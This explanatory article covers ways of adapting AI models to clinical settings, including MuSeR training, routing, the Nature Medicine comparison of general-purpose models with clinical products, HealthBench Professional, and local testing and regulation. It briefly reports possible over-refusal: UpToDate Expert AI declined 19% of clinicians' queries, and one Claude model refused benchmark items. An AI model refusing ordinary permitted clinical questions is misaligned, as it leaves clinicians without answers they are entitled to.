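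Prompting can sometimes replace medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that selects relevant worked examples, has the model write out its reasoning, and asks each multiple-choice question several times with the options shuffled. With Medprompt, a general-purpose model matched or beat medically trained models on standard tests. Unlike the nurse's question, however, the questions on those tests include the facts needed to answer them.

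### Training a model to notice what is missing

Training can also teach a model a general habit instead of one clinic's practice. *Enhancing the Medical Context-Awareness Ability of LLMs via Multifaceted Self-Refinement Learning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MuSeR, a method that trains models to notice missing facts, the user's identity and safety concerns.

The adaptation begins with invented questions. For each one, a program chooses the user's role, region, medical problem and purpose, how clear that purpose is, how complete the details are, and how formally the user writes. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, then writes a question to match. For example, the question could come from a father in a rural district who writes informally about his daughter's fever and leaves out her age.

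The model in training answers the question, then checks whether its answer lacks a decisive fact, fails to suit the person asking, or overlooks a risk. For the father's question, the criticism might be that the reply should ask the girl's age and whether she has had a convulsion. The model then rewrites its answer. Zhou and colleagues generated 100,000 questions, filtered out poor results, and trained the model on the improved answers.

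In the rewriting step, the model often ignored the criticisms when the researchers added them to its reasoning and let it continue to a new answer. It did better when they told it to revise its first answer.

The researchers also trained each model on answers from a stronger one, GPT-oss-120B, before the self-criticism stage.

| Model | Gain on HealthBench | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.7 points | 63.8% |
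| Qwen3-14B | 17.9 points | 61.8% |
| OpenPangu-7B | 25.7 points | not stated in the text |

GPT-oss-120B scored 57.6%, so copying its answers can't easily explain the whole gain. On HealthBench's hardest conversations, Qwen3-32B reached 43.1% after training. The paper reports particularly large improvements on the context-awareness criteria.

These scores have no correction for length, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. Because HealthBench scores single replies, the gains don't show that the model would use the father's answer. MuSeR may make a model more likely to ask the nurse which tests she has, but it can't supply the fact that her clinic has no laboratory.

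### Routing between specialised components

In routing, a controlling program selects which components should handle a case, and the rest stay idle. For the girl, it might call one component that assesses sick children, another that calculates doses and a third that plans the transfer to hospital. Mixture-of-experts models do a version of this internally. A learned gate sends each input to a few of the model's parts, which need not correspond to medical specialties.

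Each component can be simpler and easier to test than a single one that does everything. But if five components process the case, the clinic pays for all five to run, and the nurse waits longer. The clinic also has to test the program that controls the components. If that program classifies every fever as an infection, the case never reaches the component that would have detected heatstroke. Information can also be lost between components. The one that plans treatment may recommend a drip if its input omits that the clinic has no intravenous fluids.

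Microsoft has built a related system in which one program simulates a panel of clinical experts and works towards a diagnosis step by step. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. This result doesn't show that the system can adapt its plans when a clinic lacks equipment.

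### Models that adjust during use

All these methods require people to anticipate what the model will need. Li and colleagues want the model to do more of this itself. They propose context switching, in which a model would adjust without retraining by applying what it has already learned in a different way. For example, a model that normally classifies tumours from microscope slides would use laboratory values and clinical notes when there were no slides. In the girl's case, the model would infer from the nurse's role, the district and the lack of test results that the plan should be based mainly on examination.

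They describe three requirements. The training data has to include information about context, such as local care practices. The model has to detect and respond to changes in the user, the disease or the available data. Evaluators have to test models across many settings.

Some of the means of adapting a model to a clinical setting already exist. Current models adjust to a setting when the input describes it, as the Kenyan physicians' high ratings showed. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.5 Instant failed less often than physicians did to tailor replies to local health care. Commercial products already use retrieval and routing.

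No one has yet demonstrated a single model that reliably detects an unannounced change of setting and adjusts to combinations absent from its training data. Li and colleagues also imagine a model combining types of data that did not appear together in its training data, such as heart tracings and genetic variants, but their article doesn't present or test one. Such a model would still have to ask whether the clinic has a laboratory, so training like that tried by Zhou and colleagues could be a useful part of the proposal, provided that developers do it once rather than for each clinic.

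### General-purpose models against clinical products

A hospital can instead buy a product already adapted to medicine. *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath et al., 2026, *Nature Medicine*) compared two such products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with general-purpose models.

The first two tests used 500 questions from MedQA, a set in the style of US licensing exams, and 500 single-message conversations from HealthBench. The third used 100 anonymous queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had put to its in-house version of GPT during their work. Twelve US physicians, three per answer, rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*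 reports the scores on the first two tests.

| System | MedQA, correct | HealthBench (of 100) | Clinicians' queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500, but the gap on HealthBench was much larger. An earlier version of the study, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), used older general-purpose models and found that the clinical products had weaknesses including context awareness. On the clinicians' queries, the two clinical products did about as well as Google's AI Overviews.

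In comments the journal published, one peer reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was grading the answers, and that another OpenAI model had ranked first. No physician had checked the grades in the original version. Vishwanath and colleagues responded by adding the test with clinicians' queries and replacing the single grader with a panel of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The reviewer replied that this panel was still grading its own members, and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The researchers agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as their main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

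Both reviewers also said the general-purpose models might have seen the public test questions in training. The researchers replied that the clinicians' queries, which had never been public, produced the same overall ranking.

Another objection was that the comparison was unequal. The researchers reached the general-purpose models through a programming interface, with web search on, but had to type questions into the clinical products' websites, where hidden settings may limit the answers. The researchers replied that they had no other way to access the products. They also declined to make the answers equal in length, because length and layout affect how useful an answer is to a clinician.

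The first reviewer also wanted an error analysis. The researchers sorted by type 101 of the notes that physicians had left on some low-scoring answers. The most common fault was incomplete clinical content, followed by omitted safety information. In these notes, the physicians recorded 12 safety omissions by OpenEvidence, 3 by UpToDate and 2 to 4 by each general-purpose model. Notes were optional, so these counts are not error rates. The physicians flagged harmful content and invented information at similar rates for all the systems.

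UpToDate's low average may have a different cause from OpenEvidence's. It refused 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general-purpose models. If the physicians gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the remaining queries would be about 3.7, roughly level with the general-purpose models. The notes, which leave out refusals, also list about as many faults for UpToDate (20) as for GPT-5.2 (21). The refusals could be over-refusal or sensible deferral, depending on the queries.

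According to Spichak, OpenEvidence demanded a retraction of the study. It alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, said they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate criticised the study's small sample and lack of a rigorous standard for correct answers. A later preprint ranked OpenEvidence above general-purpose models, but the company helped to collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

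Other tests also give different rankings. OpenEvidence was among the best tools in *Battle of the Bots*, and a reviewer of the *Nature Medicine* study pointed to NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a medical product narrowly beat the best general-purpose model. The products also change quickly. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA in September, three months after the *Nature Medicine* study appeared.

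The study is good evidence that a medical label doesn't guarantee better answers. It doesn't show that specialisation is useless, because the companies keep their designs secret and the general-purpose models also had retrieval, through web search. It barely tests local fit, because the queries came from one American health system and American physicians judged the answers. The researchers didn't change the site's drugs, tests or guidelines to see whether the advice changed. They suggest that hospitals develop their own models using institutional data, but didn't test that either.

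### HealthBench Professional and ChatGPT for Clinicians

OpenAI has released a product for clinicians and a test of clinical work. ChatGPT for Clinicians launched on 22 April 2026, according to Optometry Times (2026), and is free for US physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. An outside company checks each user's licence, so the model no longer has to infer from the user's wording whether it is answering a professional.

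The product adds a search of medical sources with citations, and templates for tasks such as referral letters. Hospitals that want to connect their own data need ChatGPT for Healthcare. The nurse in the example could not sign up because the product is open only to clinicians in the US. OpenAI plans a pilot elsewhere.

HealthBench Professional covers consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that doctors wrote the conversations, and that about a third come from attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean half of a model's everyday answers are wrong.

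| Who or what answered | Score | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, with unlimited time and the internet | 43.7 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | April 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | April 2026 |
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | April 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1 | September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | September 2026 |
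| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4 | September 2026 |

The 11-point difference between the two GPT-5.4 entries is evidence that the setup around a model can matter as much as the model. The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical features and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. By September, GPT-6 Astra, which is not a clinical product, had overtaken the April product, so an advantage from adaptation may not last long.

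OpenAI scored its rivals' models as well as its own, using GPT-5.4 as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI used a reply from Claude Opus 5. The September scores include a correction for length and may not be strictly comparable with those from April.

Before the launch, doctors tried the product in 6,924 conversations during their ordinary work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. These doctors knew their patients and clinics, so they could have noticed contextual errors. Still, about one response in 250 was not rated safe and accurate, and American doctors' ratings are weak evidence of how the product would perform in a clinic without a laboratory.

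### Local checks before and after launch

In their replies to the reviewers, Vishwanath and colleagues call for testing models within a health system's own work, because this may better show whether they are useful there. One way to start is a silent trial, in which the software runs on real visits but staff don't see its answers. Evaluators compare the advice with what the clinicians did and what happened to the patients. If the model recommends a blood count for the feverish girl, the evaluators learn about the problem without anyone acting on the advice.

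Penda's software ran silently in this way for the clinicians who didn't have the tool. A chatbot is harder to test this way because it responds only when someone types a question, so staff would have to enter the cases after the visits. Silent testing also can't measure how people respond to advice, and Penda's clinicians acted on harmful advice more often than on helpful advice. Even if reviewers find no dangerous advice in 300 visits, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

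After launch, a hospital group should review errors separately for each site. If ten clinics average a 2% contextual error rate, nine could be at 1% and the tenth at 11%. Reviewing 60 randomly chosen visits at a clinic gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one error of a kind that occurs in 5% of visits. At least one reviewer should work at the clinic, because an outsider won't know about local problems such as a shortage of rapid tests.

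The clinic should also keep a fixed set of paired cases and rerun it whenever the model, a guideline or the clinic's stock changes. One pair could describe the same feverish girl with and without rapid tests in stock. Models change often. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant to free users in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. OpenAI also says that its published scores may differ slightly from ChatGPT's behaviour because the system prompts and tools differ, so the clinic has to test the product its staff use, with its own prompt and documents.

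Regulators leave much of this to hospitals. FDA's rules apply mainly to software makers. A decision-support tool that meets the four conditions for exemption needs no FDA review, and FDA does not require hospitals to run a silent trial of it. If the software counts as a medical device, its maker must show that it is safe and effective for its stated use and must report serious problems. The maker can also agree with FDA in advance on a plan for testing future updates.

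The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical devices. These requirements, which do not apply yet, would oblige makers to use data that takes account of the setting where the system will work, and to monitor the system after launch. Hospitals would have to assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify how many local cases hospitals should check.
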